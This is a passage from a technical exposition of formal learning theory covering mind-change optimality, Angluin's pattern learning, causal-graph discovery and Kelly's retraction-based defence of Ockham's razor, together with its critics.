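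Languages that contain at most i strings of 0s can be learned with i mind changes but not with fewer. The opponent is again a program, which adds a string whenever the learner's latest automaton is correct for the strings already included and the learner has changed its mind fewer than i times. Limiting how long the learner runs lets the opponent always decide whether a string belongs to the language, even if the learner never answers again.

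Fenner and colleagues extend this hierarchy through all the constructive ordinals, using the classes that the ringed-swan examples are based on. A single learner attains the least bound on each of these classes when its counter starts at the right ordinal. Each class contains only finite languages, so the class of all finite languages includes every class in the hierarchy. A program can learn this larger class too, but because the class includes all the others, no constructive ordinal is a large enough bound for it.

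Allowing the final automaton a fixed number of errors doesn't reduce the number of mind changes needed, but allowing any finite number can. For a finite language, a learner can say from the start that there are no subsequences and never change its mind, because that answer is wrong about only finitely many strings.

Several learners can also work as a team in which only one has to be right. Two learners with one change each can replace a single learner with three changes, because one can give the single learner's first two answers and the other its last two. They cannot always replace a learner with four changes. Conversely, a single learner may need five changes to replace the pair, and five are always enough. For b learners with c changes each, where b is at least 2 and c at least 1, the limit of three becomes b(c+1)−1 and the limit of five becomes 2b(c+1)−3.

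## Methods that make no avoidable mind change

A method can have the best possible bound for a problem and still change its answer more often than it needs to, as the hasty learner on COINIT does. The remedy is to require the best bound anew as evidence comes in, but this requirement needs an exact definition.

Luo and Schulte call a conjecture *valid* if it is a definite answer that fits the evidence so far. Neither ? nor a refuted answer is valid. Let MC(e) be the smallest mind-change bound that any convergent method can guarantee from evidence e onward. A convergent method is *uniformly mind-change optimal* if it has a counter that

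- starts at the best bound for the whole problem;
- equals MC(e) after every body of evidence e on which the method's conjecture is valid.

The hasty learner fails this test. If the first number is 5, her answer "all whole numbers" is valid and MC(e) is 5, but her counter must be at least 10.

The definition requires nothing while the conjecture is invalid, because the inquirer may still have to make a change that she could not have avoided. Suppose the target is {0}, {0, 1, 2} or {0, 1, 3}. If she sees only 0, she must eventually answer {0}. If a 1 then appears, it refutes {0} but doesn't settle which of the other two sets is right. Someone who began at this point could withhold an answer until the 2 or the 3 appeared and never change her mind, so the best bound is now 0. An inquirer who keeps her refuted answer until then still has one change to make. It is her only change, and going back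 to ? on seeing the 1 would also have counted as one. She would violate a requirement to attain MC(e) at every stage, but only because of when she makes the change.

Luo adopts that stricter requirement in his 2007 thesis and calls it "strong mind change optimality". Under it, the inquirer in this example must withdraw {0} as soon as she sees the 1, so that she doesn't keep asserting something she knows to be false.

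### Keeping an answer until the order falls

By the characterization theorem, MC(e) is the smallest ordinal at least as large as the accumulation order of every hypothesis that fits e. We call this the *remaining order*. It never rises, because further evidence can only rule hypotheses out.

A method is *order-driven* if, once it has given a valid answer, it keeps that answer at least until the remaining order falls. Every uniformly optimal method is order-driven. Suppose an optimal inquirer gives a valid answer when the remaining order is 3, so her counter is also 3. If she changed her mind while the remaining order was still 3, her counter would drop to 2 or less, but an opponent could still force three more changes.

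This condition restricts the answers she can give. If the remaining order is finite, at least one hypothesis that fits the evidence has that order. If her answer fits the evidence, it must be the only such hypothesis with that order. Otherwise an opponent could choose a rival with the same order and show her its members until she switched to it. The rival would fit the evidence throughout, so she would have changed her mind without the remaining order falling. When several hypotheses tie for the highest order, an optimal inquirer can't choose a hypothesis that fits the evidence. She has to withhold an answer or keep one that has been refuted.

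When the remaining order is infinite, possibly no hypothesis has that order, as in COINIT before the first number appears. An optimal learner may then start with any guess, such as L₇.

Luo and Schulte also prove a converse. A convergent, order-driven method is uniformly optimal if every change of mind takes it to a valid answer. Its counter equals the remaining order whenever its answer is valid, and otherwise keeps its previous value. Each change of mind therefore sets the counter to the current remaining order. That order has fallen since the last valid answer, or since the start if there was none, so the counter falls too. If changes to invalid answers were allowed, a method whose answer had just been refuted could switch repeatedly between other refuted answers. The order-driven condition wouldn't prevent this once the remaining order had fallen below its value at the method's last valid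 answer.

Every class with a mind-change bound has a uniformly optimal method, if the method need not be computable. Luo and Schulte leave open whether there is a class that some program can learn with the best bound but no program can learn in a uniformly optimal way.

### When two patterns are equally good

Ties occur even among *one-variable patterns*, whose only variable, x, may occur more than once. With the letters 0 and 1, the pattern 1x generates every string of two or more letters that starts with 1, x0 generates every string of two or more letters that ends in 0, and x generates every nonempty string.

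In 1980 Dana Angluin described an algorithm that learns these patterns from examples. It looks for patterns that fit the sample as tightly as possible, meaning no other one-variable pattern fits the sample and generates a strictly smaller language. If there are several, it picks one of the longest.

Suppose the target is x and the first three strings are 10, 00 and 11. After 10, the patterns 1x and x0 both fit as tightly as possible and have the same length, so the algorithm picks one arbitrarily, say 1x. The string 00 rules out 1x, so the algorithm switches to x0. Then 11 rules out x0, so the algorithm switches to x.

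| Strings seen | Patterns that fit | Remaining order | Angluin's algorithm | Optimal learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1x, x0, x | 1 | 1x | ? |
| 10, 00 | x0, x | 1 | x0 | x0 |
| 10, 00, 11 | x | 0 | x | x |

Angluin's algorithm changes its answer twice, and the optimal learner changes once. The avoidable change is from 1x to x0, which happens while the remaining order is still 1. Starting with x0 would not have helped, because the strings could have come in the order 10, 11, 00. Any learner that chooses between 1x and x0 after seeing only 10 risks two changes. To guarantee at most one, a learner must wait until the evidence favours one of the two patterns.

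Luo and Schulte give a quick test for when the learner can stop waiting. The learner names a pattern p that fits the sample once the sample contains two strings made from p by replacing x with two different single letters. For x0, the strings 00 and 10 are enough. Angluin showed that any one-variable pattern that generates both strings also generates everything p does, so p has the highest order of all the patterns that fit. The test can be run in time proportional to the amount of data. However, it sometimes makes the learner wait longer than necessary. After 10, 00 and 11, only the pattern x is left, but the learner can't name it until the strings 0 and 1 have both appeared. Until then, it repeats x0, which 11 has refuted.

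The learner doesn't have to stay silent during a tie. Luo's thesis also considers learners that answer with a set of hypotheses and change their minds only when the new set is not contained in the old one. Such a learner could say "1x or x0" after the first string, narrow this to x0 after the second, and change its mind only at the third. For classes of finite accumulation order, Luo proves that these learners have the same best bound as those that name one hypothesis or withhold, so a learner can report a tie without risking an extra change, as long as it doesn't break the tie.

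### The cost of waiting

If the target is 1x and the first two strings are 10 and 11, an algorithm that guesses 1x after seeing 10 is right one string earlier than the optimal learner, which waits for 11. Strings may repeat, so 10 could appear a thousand times before 11, and the optimal learner would withhold its guess the whole time. Luo observes that an algorithm like Angluin's never converges later than the optimal learner and sometimes converges earlier.

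In Schulte's terms, one method *dominates* another in convergence time if it converges at least as early on every possible stream and earlier on at least one. His emerald riddle, introduced earlier, illustrates the conflict between speed and stability. The emeralds are either all green or all "grue", Goodman's word for green before a fixed date and blue from then on. Suppose the date arrives with the 100th emerald, a case Schulte calls the one-shot riddle.

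| Truth | Inquirer who waits | Inquirer who starts with "all green" |
|---|---|---|
| All green | right from the 100th emerald, no changes | right from the start, no changes |
| All grue | right from the 100th emerald, no changes | right from the 100th emerald, one change |

The inquirer who starts with "all green" dominates the one who waits, and so does one who starts with "all grue". The second is right from the start if the emeralds are grue, and from the 100th emerald if they are green. Neither guesser dominates the other, so in this problem the aim of speed requires a guess but does not favour green over grue.

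Schulte proves that no other convergent method dominates a convergent method exactly when, after any evidence, there is a possible stream on which the method keeps its current answer forever. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose an inquirer withholds, or gives an answer that she is bound to abandon. Among the streams that continue her evidence, take one on which she converges soonest. A rival method can give the correct answer for that stream until she converges to it, and copy her everywhere else. The rival converges earlier on that stream and no later on any other, so it dominates hers. An undominated convergent method therefore never withholds an answer.

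How many extra mind changes this requires depends on the problem. Suppose the emeralds could be all green, or could turn blue from the 10th, the 20th or the 30th onward. An inquirer who waits until only one possibility remains needs no changes. An undominated inquirer needs at least one, and her opening answer determines whether one is enough. If she starts with "all green", the first blue emerald refutes her answer and shows which alternative is true. If she starts with "blue from the 30th", any evidence that refutes it leaves only one possibility. But if she starts with "blue from the 10th" and the 10th emerald is green, three possibilities remain. She has to name one at once, and may have to change again.

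Schulte generalizes this example into a recursive calculation of how many changes an opening answer H may require. Suppose first that the inquirer may withhold after giving up H:

- H requires at least one change if it could be false.
- H requires at least n + 1 changes if there is a possible stream on which another answer H′ is correct, and H′ would require at least n changes as a new opening answer after any finite part of that stream.

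For an undominated method, H also requires at least n + 1 changes if some finite evidence refutes H and every remaining answer would require at least n. This condition makes "blue from the 10th" a bad opening answer, because if the 10th emerald is green, each of the three remaining answers could still be false. Comparing the two calculations shows how many extra changes a method may need in order to be fast.

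Speed and stability do not conflict in some problems where waiting cannot settle the question. If the emeralds could turn blue at any time, starting with "all green" is best for both, just as generalizing was for the ravens. The same is true if the colour can change back and forth up to n times. The only undominated method that never needs more than n mind changes outputs "all green" for as long as every emerald has been green.

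When the two aims do conflict, an inquirer who puts stability first still has no reason to keep waiting once a single hypothesis has the highest order. For classes in which no chain of larger and larger hypotheses exceeds some fixed finite length, Luo's thesis identifies a single fastest method among the strongly optimal ones. That method names the hypothesis with the highest order when there is exactly one, and withholds a verdict otherwise.

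### Conservation laws in particle physics

A conservation law assigns each kind of particle a number, such as its electric charge, and requires the total to be the same before and after every reaction. Physicists use these laws to explain why some reactions never occur. Schulte's method for finding them is the subspace learner described earlier, which adopts the strictest laws that fit the observed reactions.

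The method has to permit some unobserved reactions. If physicists have seen A and B turn into C, and C turn into D, then any law that both reactions obey also permits A and B to turn into D. The method permits only the observed reactions and combinations of them like this one.

With n kinds of particle, the problem has n dimensions, so the method needs at most n mind changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts n at around 200, which must include composite particles such as the proton. Each change eliminates one of the n independent laws that the method starts with, so a method that changed its mind n times would have found that nothing is conserved.

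Stability doesn't require waiting here, because the smallest subspace that contains the observed reactions is always unique. The method always gives an answer that could be final, so it is undominated as well as uniformly optimal. The encyclopedia calls it the only method that minimizes mind changes, which is slightly too strong, because an inquirer could withhold judgment for the first ten reactions and then follow the method without needing more changes. Luo and Schulte state more carefully that it is the only uniformly optimal method whose conjectures are always valid.

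On the available evidence, the method's laws make the same predictions as the conservation of charge, baryon number, lepton number, muon number and tau number in the Standard Model. Schulte later extended the method to posit unseen particles when that allows the laws to rule out more reactions, and the extended version rediscovered the electron antineutrino. With this extension, however, an inquirer may have to choose between fewer laws and fewer unseen particles.

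### Causal graphs

Ties matter more when the question is which variables directly influence which others. A *causal graph* shows these influences as arrows. Schulte, Luo and Russell Greiner treated finding such a graph as a learning problem with correlations as the evidence. The inquirer looks for graphs that explain all the observed correlations with the fewest direct links. She names a graph if it is the only one and withholds judgment if there are several. According to the encyclopedia, this method minimizes mind changes.

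Suppose that the first evidence about three variables A, B and C is that every pair is correlated. Two links are enough to explain this, with one variable in the middle connecting the other two. Any of the three could be in the middle, so the inquirer withholds. (Graphs count as the same answer if they differ only in arrow directions that correlations cannot reveal.)

She then finds that A and C are still correlated when B is held fixed, so B is not the variable that connects them. B and C are also still correlated when A is held fixed, which rules out A. Only C is left, so she names the graph with C in the middle. If A and B later prove to be correlated with C held fixed, she needs all three links and changes her mind once. An inquirer who guessed at the start might have put B in the middle, then A, then C, and then added the third link, changing her mind three times.

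The accumulation order of a graph is the number of possible links it leaves out. With k variables there are k(k−1)/2 possible links, so the bound for the whole problem is 3 for three variables and 45 for ten.

Luo proves that carrying out the fastest optimal method exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient program can do it in every case unless P = NP. The theory also assumes that every reported correlation is real, which a finite sample can't guarantee. Luo therefore designed an approximate version, which searches for a high-scoring graph and requires it to account for the correlations that pass a statistical test. He compared it with standard algorithms on data from randomly generated networks. When samples were small, the standard algorithms found far fewer links than the true graphs contained. His version missed fewer of the true links but added more false ones.

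### An open problem about patterns

Luo and Schulte's learner handles patterns with one variable. Designing an optimal learner for patterns with any number of variables requires knowing each pattern's accumulation order. Only finitely many patterns fit a given string, so this order equals the length of the longest chain of successively larger pattern languages above the pattern's own language. In *Compute Inclusion Depth of a Pattern*, Luo (2005) called this length the *inclusion depth* and asked whether a program can compute it.

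For example, the pattern 0x₁1 generates the strings of three or more letters that start with 0 and end in 1. With the letters 0 and 1, the longest chain from the pattern that generates everything down to this one has four steps:

| Pattern | Strings it generates |
|---|---|
| x₁ | all nonempty strings |
| x₁x₂ | strings of at least two letters |
| x₁1 | strings of at least two letters that end in 1 |
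| x₁x₂1 | strings of at least three letters that end in 1 |
| 0x₁1 | strings of at least three letters that start with 0 and end in 1 |

Luo conjectured that the inclusion depth of any pattern p is 2|p| − #var(p) − 1, where |p| is the number of symbols in p and #var(p) is the number of different variables. For 0x₁1 this gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4.

The depth is at least this large. We can build any pattern from x₁ using three kinds of step: splitting a variable into two new ones, replacing a variable with a letter, or making two variables the same. Each step makes the language strictly smaller and raises 2|p| − #var(p) by exactly 1. Since this quantity is 1 for x₁, the steps form a chain of the conjectured length.

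It is not known whether a longer chain can exist. Luo points out that the formula would follow if 2|p| − #var(p) were always larger for the smaller of two nested languages. This is hard to establish because one pattern's language can lie inside another's even when no substitution turns the second pattern into the first. If substitutions explained every case, a program could decide whether one language lies inside another by checking finitely many of them. Jiang and colleagues proved in 1993 that no program can decide this for all patterns. *The Equivalence Problem of E-Pattern Languages with Length Constraints is Undecidable* (2024) cites Saarela's stronger result that inclusion is undecidable even for patterns made up only of variables, over a two-letter alphabet. Neither result settles Luo's question, since computing the depth may not require comparing arbitrary pairs of patterns.

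If the formula is correct, a learner who has seen one string of n letters needs at most 2n − 1 further changes. Suppose the first string is 01. The learner names the pattern 01, which has no variables and generates only that string. If the next strings are 11, 00 and 0, she changes to x₁1, then x₁x₂, then x₁, reaching the formula's maximum of three changes.

Luo's thesis settles the question for patterns that all have the same length n, since the order of each is n − #var(p). For the general case, he checked by computer that 2|p| − #var(p) meets the requirement for all patterns of up to seven symbols, so any counterexample must include a longer pattern. He reissued the problem in 2026 without a solution, and nobody appears to have published one since.

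## Retractions and the preference for simple theories

Only problems with a mind-change bound have uniformly optimal methods, which make no avoidable mind changes. Many scientific questions have no such bound. For example, a physicist counting the kinds of particle may always discover another. The philosopher Kevin Kelly found a way to compare methods on these questions and used it to defend Ockham's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest theory compatible with the evidence.

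It is hard to explain how this principle could help anyone find the truth. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, compares it to a broken thermometer, because it favours simple theories however complex the truth is. Giving simple theories a higher probability from the start assumes what needs to be shown. People who prefer simple theories converge to the truth, but this doesn't explain the principle's value, since people who start with complex theories can converge too. Salmon made the same complaint, and Kelly and Schulte began to study retractions to answer it.

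Kelly's argument implies that someone who prefers simple theories takes a more direct route to the truth, whatever the truth is. It doesn't imply that simple theories are more likely to be true. He illustrates this with a lost driver who asks a resident of a small town for the way home. She sends every driver to the same highway entrance, without knowing where any of them lives. A driver who ignores her ends up on a mountain track, turns round, and passes her again on his way to the highway. Kelly writes that he thought of the argument after getting lost on a trip to Niagara Falls. His earlier version, based on ordinals, was complicated and didn't cover standard cases of choosing between models.

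### Counting effects

In Kelly's terms, an *effect* is something that never appears if it does not exist, but may appear arbitrarily late if it does. Suppose a physicist measures a curve more and more precisely. If the curve is a flat line, her measurements will always fit a very slightly tilted line too. If the line is tilted, some measurement will eventually rule out a flat one, which is an effect. Her measurements will still fit a slightly bent curve, so another effect may follow.

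In Kelly's simplest example, an apparatus emits particles at irregular intervals. The inquirer knows that it will emit only finitely many, and wants to know how many. We assume that she never sees two at once. In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, Kelly (2007) asks which effects will appear rather than how many. This is the problem of identifying a finite set. Neither version has an ordinal bound, because another particle or effect can always appear.

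Kelly counts *retractions*, the times an inquirer gives up something she has asserted, whether or not she replaces it. If she always either names one number or withholds an answer, her retractions are the same as her mind changes.

An opponent can force any convergent method to retract at least n times by showing it n particles, much as he forced reversals with black swans. He waits before the first particle and after each one until the inquirer answers with the number shown so far. By the end she has given the answers 0, 1, …, n in that order, possibly with others in between, so she has retracted at least n times. An inquirer who always answers with the number of particles seen so far retracts exactly n times, because her answer changes only when a particle appears.

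An inquirer who concludes more than the evidence shows can end up reversing her verdict more often. The table compares the inquirer who counts with a hasty one who expects a third particle as soon as she has seen two.

| Observation | Counting inquirer | Her retractions | Hasty inquirer | Her retractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first particle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second particle | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
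| a long pause | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| third particle, then nothing more | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The hasty inquirer has the right answer after the second particle, but she can't keep it indefinitely while nothing happens. If there were only two particles, she would then never converge. The opponent waits until she goes back to 2, and only then shows the third particle. Her extra retraction corresponds to the driver's U-turn. (Genin and Kelly later built a separate argument on such returns to an abandoned answer.)

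### A worst case for each number of effects

If the third particle had appeared immediately after the second, the hasty inquirer would have retracted only twice and the counting inquirer three times, so counting is not better on every stream. Its overall worst case is no better either, because an opponent can force any number of retractions from either inquirer by showing enough particles.

Kelly therefore groups the possible streams by the number of effects still to come, which he calls a stream's *empirical complexity*, and compares the worst cases within each group. Computer scientists compare programs in a similar way. A program's running time usually has no limit over all inputs, so they compare the worst cases for inputs of the same length.

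Suppose both inquirers have just answered after the second particle. The table gives the largest total number of retractions that an opponent can force from each.

| Particles still to come | Counting inquirer | Hasty inquirer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| k | k + 2 | k + 3 |

The hasty inquirer is worse off by one retraction in every group.

Kelly compares an inquirer only with others who have given the same answers so far, so the comparison concerns only what can still happen. Suppose an inquirer falls asleep, misses the third particle, and then learns of the third and fourth together, so that her answer moves straight from 2 to 4. She has avoided a retraction, and she might think that she can now guess 5 without being worse off. But she is worse off than someone who has also avoided that retraction and doesn't guess ahead.

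Averages would not support the razor in the same way. Suppose the question is only whether any particle will appear. A counting inquirer answers "none" until she sees one. Her rival starts with "some" and switches to "none" if no particle has appeared by noon. Let the first particle appear before noon with probability 0.6, after noon with probability 0.1, and never with probability 0.3. The counting inquirer retracts once if a particle appears, so her expected number of retractions is 0.7. Her rival retracts once if no particle appears and twice if the first one appears after noon, so her expected number is 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

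Kelly shows that the counting inquirer has the lower average only if the probability of a particle before noon is below one half. To defend the razor by comparing averages against every such rival, however long she waits before switching, we would have to assume that the simple answer is at least as probable as the complex one. Kelly wants to avoid that kind of assumption, but his argument is then of little use to someone with good evidence that a third particle is coming. If she cares about her average rather than her worst case, she may do better to anticipate it.

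### False answers and late retractions

In his 2007 paper, Kelly also compares methods by how many false answers they give and when they retract. The number of false answers matters only when no more particles are to come. Then an inquirer who answers with the number seen so far gives no more false answers, while one who guesses a higher number gives at least one. If at least one more particle is to come, no convergent method has a limit on its false answers, because the opponent can let the inquirer repeat "2" as often as he likes before he shows the third particle.

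The timing of retractions matters to someone who has already departed from the razor. Suppose an inquirer answers 1 before seeing any particles. At the next stage, she could go back to 0 or wait. An opponent can force the same number of retractions in either case, so the number alone gives her no reason to go back now, but she has one if late retractions are worse than early ones.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, acknowledge that economists usually discount later losses, which would favour delaying retractions. They reply that even a true belief isn't knowledge if true information could force someone to give it up, so giving it up sooner brings that person closer to knowledge.

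Kelly counts one record of false answers and retractions as better than another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so he doesn't need to decide how many false answers are as bad as one retraction.

### The efficiency theorem

Kelly's theorem concerns two conditions on an inquirer's answers:

- she gives either the simplest answer compatible with experience or no answer;
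- once she has given the simplest answer, she keeps it for as long as it remains the simplest.

Kelly calls the second condition *stalwartness*. In the particle problem, the simplest answer is the number of particles seen so far.

A method is *efficient* at a given stage if, in every group of streams, its worst case is at least as good as that of any other convergent method with the same past answers. It is *strongly beaten* if one such method has a better worst case in every group. The theorem states that, for a convergent method and any body of evidence, the following are equivalent:

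1. The method meets both conditions from then on.
2. The method is efficient from then on.
3. The method is never strongly beaten from then on.

An inquirer who meets both conditions retracts at most once per effect, and we have seen that an opponent can force that many retractions from anyone. If she breaks the first condition by guessing ahead, the opponent waits until she returns to the simplest answer. If she breaks the second, she drops that answer too soon. In both cases she has made a retraction she could have avoided, and the opponent can still force one more for each effect.

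An inquirer can also break the first condition by keeping an answer that the data have refuted. If she still answers 2 after the third particle, she may retract no more often than the counting inquirer, but she retracts later. This is a fault only if the timing of retractions matters as well as their number. When Kelly and Mayo-Wilson count retractions alone, they have to assume that a method never gives a refuted answer, but they can drop this assumption once they include retraction times.

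In the abstract of his 2007 paper, Kelly recommends "always choosing the simplest theory", but the theorem also permits withholding judgment. As in the raven example, the theorem doesn't specify when an inquirer must start answering.

Minimizing retractions does require the inquirer to withhold judgment when the simplest theories are tied. Suppose the apparatus emits two kinds of particle, A and B, in any finite numbers, and she hears the first one rattling inside before she can see which kind it is. "One A" and "one B" are then equally simple. If she guesses A, the opponent can show her a B, forcing a retraction that she would have avoided by waiting. He can still force another retraction for each later particle.

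### Randomized methods

In some games, a player can improve her worst case by choosing at random. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that you always play rock will beat you every time, but if you choose each option with equal probability, he can't expect to win more often than he loses. Kelly's original theorem considered only methods whose answers are fixed by the evidence, so Kelly and Mayo-Wilson asked whether an inquirer could retract less by using chance.

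They found that she can't. A randomized method converges if its probability of giving the right answer approaches 1. An opponent who knows the method can calculate the probability of each answer at every stage. He shows no particles until the probability that the inquirer answers 0 is above 0.99, then shows one particle and waits until the probability that she answers 1 is above 0.99. The probability that she answers 0 has then fallen by more than 0.98. After three particles, such falls add up to more than 2.94, and the expected number of retractions is at least as large as their sum. By waiting for probabilities even closer to 1, he can bring the total as close to 3 as he likes. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent has to move without knowing how your random choice will turn out, but here he can wait until the answer is almost certain.

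The theorem also holds for randomized methods, with suitable changes to the definitions. It holds whether we count expected retractions or add up the drops in each answer's probability, and it still holds when we take false answers and the times of retractions into account. The inquirer may use chance to decide when to start answering. But if she flips a fair coin at every stage to decide whether to give the simplest answer or none, each flip after the first has a one in four chance of causing a retraction.

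### Simplicity ranks

Schulte's version of the argument uses a hypothesis's accumulation order, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its *simplicity rank*. Simpler hypotheses have higher ranks. Kelly instead measures complexity, which increases with the number of effects. If the apparatus can emit at most ten particles, "no particles" has rank 10 and complexity 0, and "ten particles" has rank 0 and complexity 10. Without such a limit, no hypothesis is ever isolated, so none has a rank.

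The encyclopedia's Ockham theorem applies to problems whose best mind-change bound is a whole number. It states that a method is mind-change optimal exactly when it meets two conditions:

- whenever it adopts a hypothesis, that hypothesis is the only one of the highest rank that fits the evidence;
- whenever it changes its mind, the latest observation has refuted the hypothesis that was uniquely simplest just before.

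These conditions closely resemble Kelly's. But Schulte's theorem compares methods by their worst case over all possible streams, so it requires a bound, whereas Kelly's requires only a worst case for each degree of complexity.

The two theories can disagree about ties. Suppose again that the inquirer hears a particle she can't yet see. This time, she knows there will be one A, one B or two Bs. Only "one B" can give way to another hypothesis after its particle has appeared, so it has rank 1 and the others have rank 0. Schulte's theorem therefore lets her answer "one B" at once. She may have to change her mind once, but no method can guarantee fewer changes. On Kelly's measure, "one A" and "one B" are equally simple, so she should wait. The table shows why.

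| Truth | Most retractions if she answers "one B" at once | Most retractions if she waits |
|---|---|---|
| one A or one B | 1 | 0 |
| two Bs | 1 | 1 |

Waiting is better in the first group and no worse in the second. Schulte's theorem doesn't reflect this advantage because it uses only the larger number in each column. But the hasty inquirer isn't strongly beaten either, since she does equally well in the second group. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson exclude such problems from their theorem by requiring that no series of possible effects stops while another continues.

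### Infinitely many kinds of grue

In the one-shot riddle, emeralds could change from green to blue on only one date, so an inquirer could wait for that date and never change her mind. The version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for the Ockham theorem has a hypothesis "all emeralds are grue(t)" for every whole number t, with the change to blue at the t-th emerald. The first blue emerald proves one of these hypotheses, so they all have rank 0. Removing them leaves only "all emeralds are green", so it has rank 1 and is the simplest.

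"All green" has this rank only because there are infinitely many possible dates. If there were a last one, a green emerald on that date would prove that all emeralds are green, and every hypothesis would have rank 0.

As with the ravens, an inquirer who starts with "all green" changes her mind at most once, while an opponent can force an inquirer who starts with a grue hypothesis to change her mind twice.

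Goodman meant his riddle to show that "green" seems simpler than "grue" only because of the language we use. Suppose the change comes at the 100th emerald, and let "bleen" mean the reverse of "grue". Someone who grew up with these words would describe an unbroken series of green emeralds as a change from grue to bleen. Simplicity ranks depend only on which observations prove which hypotheses, so they are the same in either language.

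Not everyone accepted this when Schulte presented his work at a 2012 workshop. According to *Ockham Workshop, Day 2* (2012), a blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, the consensus was that "all green" is simpler if we describe the data as green or blue, but not if we describe them as grue or bleen.

Both views can be right, depending on what changes with the language. If we only rename the colours, the ranks stay the same. But people who speak of grue and bleen might also take different hypotheses seriously. Suppose they think that emeralds are either all grue, or grue up to some point and bleen afterwards. "All emeralds are green" then involves a change, since it means that emeralds are grue before the 100th and bleen from then on. It has rank 0, while "all emeralds are grue" has rank 1. An efficient inquirer who shared these assumptions would answer "all grue" after seeing 50 green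 emeralds.

Schulte accepts this consequence. Chart had devised a version of the riddle in which the same analysis favours grue, and Schulte replied that this example proves his approach has no bias towards green. But then the approach doesn't solve Goodman's riddle by itself, because counting mind changes gives us no reason to consider one set of hypotheses rather than another.

### What "complexity" and "faster" mean

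Since simplicity depends on the set of hypotheses, one might suspect that Kelly and his colleagues chose their definitions to make the theorems true. In *Occam's Razor* (2016), Shalizi makes a milder version of this complaint, calling the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" "less-than-compelling". He favours Kelly's idea, though he discloses that Kelly is a friend, and expects that the problem can be fixed.

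Kelly's general definition of complexity is based on which sequences of answers an opponent can force from every convergent method. Because the definition already refers to retractions, it is no surprise that choosing the simplest answer avoids unnecessary ones. Kelly's defence is that the definition also gives the expected results in cases where we already have a view. It picks out the terms of a polynomial, the links in a causal graph and the violations of a conservation law as the relevant effects.

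It also gives some less familiar results, because complexity depends on the question. In his 2005 paper, Kelly points out that if we ask whether a refutable law is true, yes counts as the simplest answer until an observation refutes the law. He presents this as an advantage, because statisticians also treat such a law as the default hypothesis in a test. But if emeralds can have any sequence of colours, "all emeralds are grue(100)" is refutable too. After 50 green emeralds, the efficient answer is yes if we ask only whether that claim is true, and also yes if we ask only whether all emeralds are green, although the two claims can't both be true.

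"Faster" is misleading if it suggests reaching the truth sooner. The theorem measures how often and when an inquirer retracts, but not how long she goes without an answer. By this measure, an inquirer who withholds judgment for a million stages is as efficient as one who answers immediately. As the pattern and emerald examples showed, avoiding mind changes can even mean settling on the truth later.

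### Why retractions should count

Philosophers often object that changing one's mind is an inconvenience, irrelevant to whether a belief is justified. In his 2005 paper, Kelly answers that scientists rightly disapprove strongly of retracted articles, because a retraction is a visible sign that something went wrong. Others see changes of mind as a sign of progress, and he replies that this is true only of the necessary changes.

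He also offers an argument by induction. Everyone agrees that it matters whether a claim is verifiable, which means that a method can start by answering "no" and reach the truth with at most one mind change. If being one change away from something that matters also matters, then so does being two changes away, and so on for any number. The argument gives a reason to care how many mind changes a question requires, but it less clearly gives an inquirer a reason to avoid an extra one, since she will reach the truth either way.

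Kelly and Mayo-Wilson address this more directly. They hold that a method justifies belief through its connection with the truth, and that this connection is weaker when a method reverses course needlessly than when it takes the most direct route. This will not persuade someone who thinks that only reaching the truth matters, however a method gets there. But the objection that retractions are merely a practical matter is now weaker, because the direct route leads to the truth and not, say, to a theory that is easy to use. Fitzpatrick (2013) criticizes Kelly's argument in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* but agrees that we shouldn't dismiss it on these grounds.

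### Confidence in the next prediction

Fitzpatrick's own objection is that efficiency gives us no reason to trust what a theory predicts now. Passengers board an aircraft because they are confident that the accepted laws of aerodynamics will still hold tomorrow. A grue-like rival to those laws could fit every flight so far and imply that the aircraft will crash tomorrow. Kelly holds that only simplicity can decide between such theories. If so, Fitzpatrick argues, a justification for preferring simple theories should give the passengers some reason for their confidence. Kelly's argument shows only that choosing the accepted laws avoids unnecessary retractions in the long run, which doesn't make them more likely than the rival to be right about tomorrow.

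Salmon had made the same objection to Popper, who held that scientists can fail to refute a theory but never confirm it. Salmon compared removing confirmation from science to an operation that kills the patient.

Fitzpatrick considers two replies on Kelly's behalf. The first is that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so it is unreasonable to ask for more than efficiency. Fitzpatrick agrees that the problem is unsolved, but thinks prediction is so central to science that an account which supports no predictions is not a solution either. The second reply is that an inquirer could assign probabilities to theories in a way that makes her converge efficiently, and use these as her degrees of confidence. Fitzpatrick answers that she would still have chosen the probabilities to serve a long-run goal, so they would give her no reason to expect tomorrow's flight to be safe.

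The objection is correct about what the theorem proves. In the particle problem, an opponent can show another particle at any stage, and the inquirer has no more reason to rule this out after a thousand days without a new particle than after one. The theorem determines which number she should give if she gives one, but not how confident she should be in it. Kelly himself writes that no non-circular argument can show that Ockham's razor points at the truth immediately.

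Whether this makes the argument inadequate depends on how much we need simplicity to justify. Fitzpatrick mentions the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that when scientists seem to rely on simplicity, they are often relying on background knowledge about the subject. If engineers rule out the grue-like theory of flight this way, that knowledge can justify the passengers' confidence, and the razor doesn't have to.

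## Harmful reversals and reversals under random sampling

The bounds in the earlier sections count every change of mind alike, even though replacing a false answer with the true one helps the inquirer and the reverse does harm. Genin and Kelly's *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness* defends Ockham's razor as a way to avoid the harmful changes. Genin then extended the idea to random samples, where finite evidence rarely refutes a hypothesis and the earlier ways of counting mind changes no longer work.

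### Losing a true answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts mind changes by whether the old and new answers are true. A change from a false answer to the true one is *progressive*, and a change from the true answer to a false one is *regressive*. An inquirer can also replace one false answer with another.

If the contrarian ornithologist switches to "all ravens are black" after seeing ten black ravens and then sees a white one, her switch was a regressive change, because her original answer was true. The generalizer's one change is always progressive.

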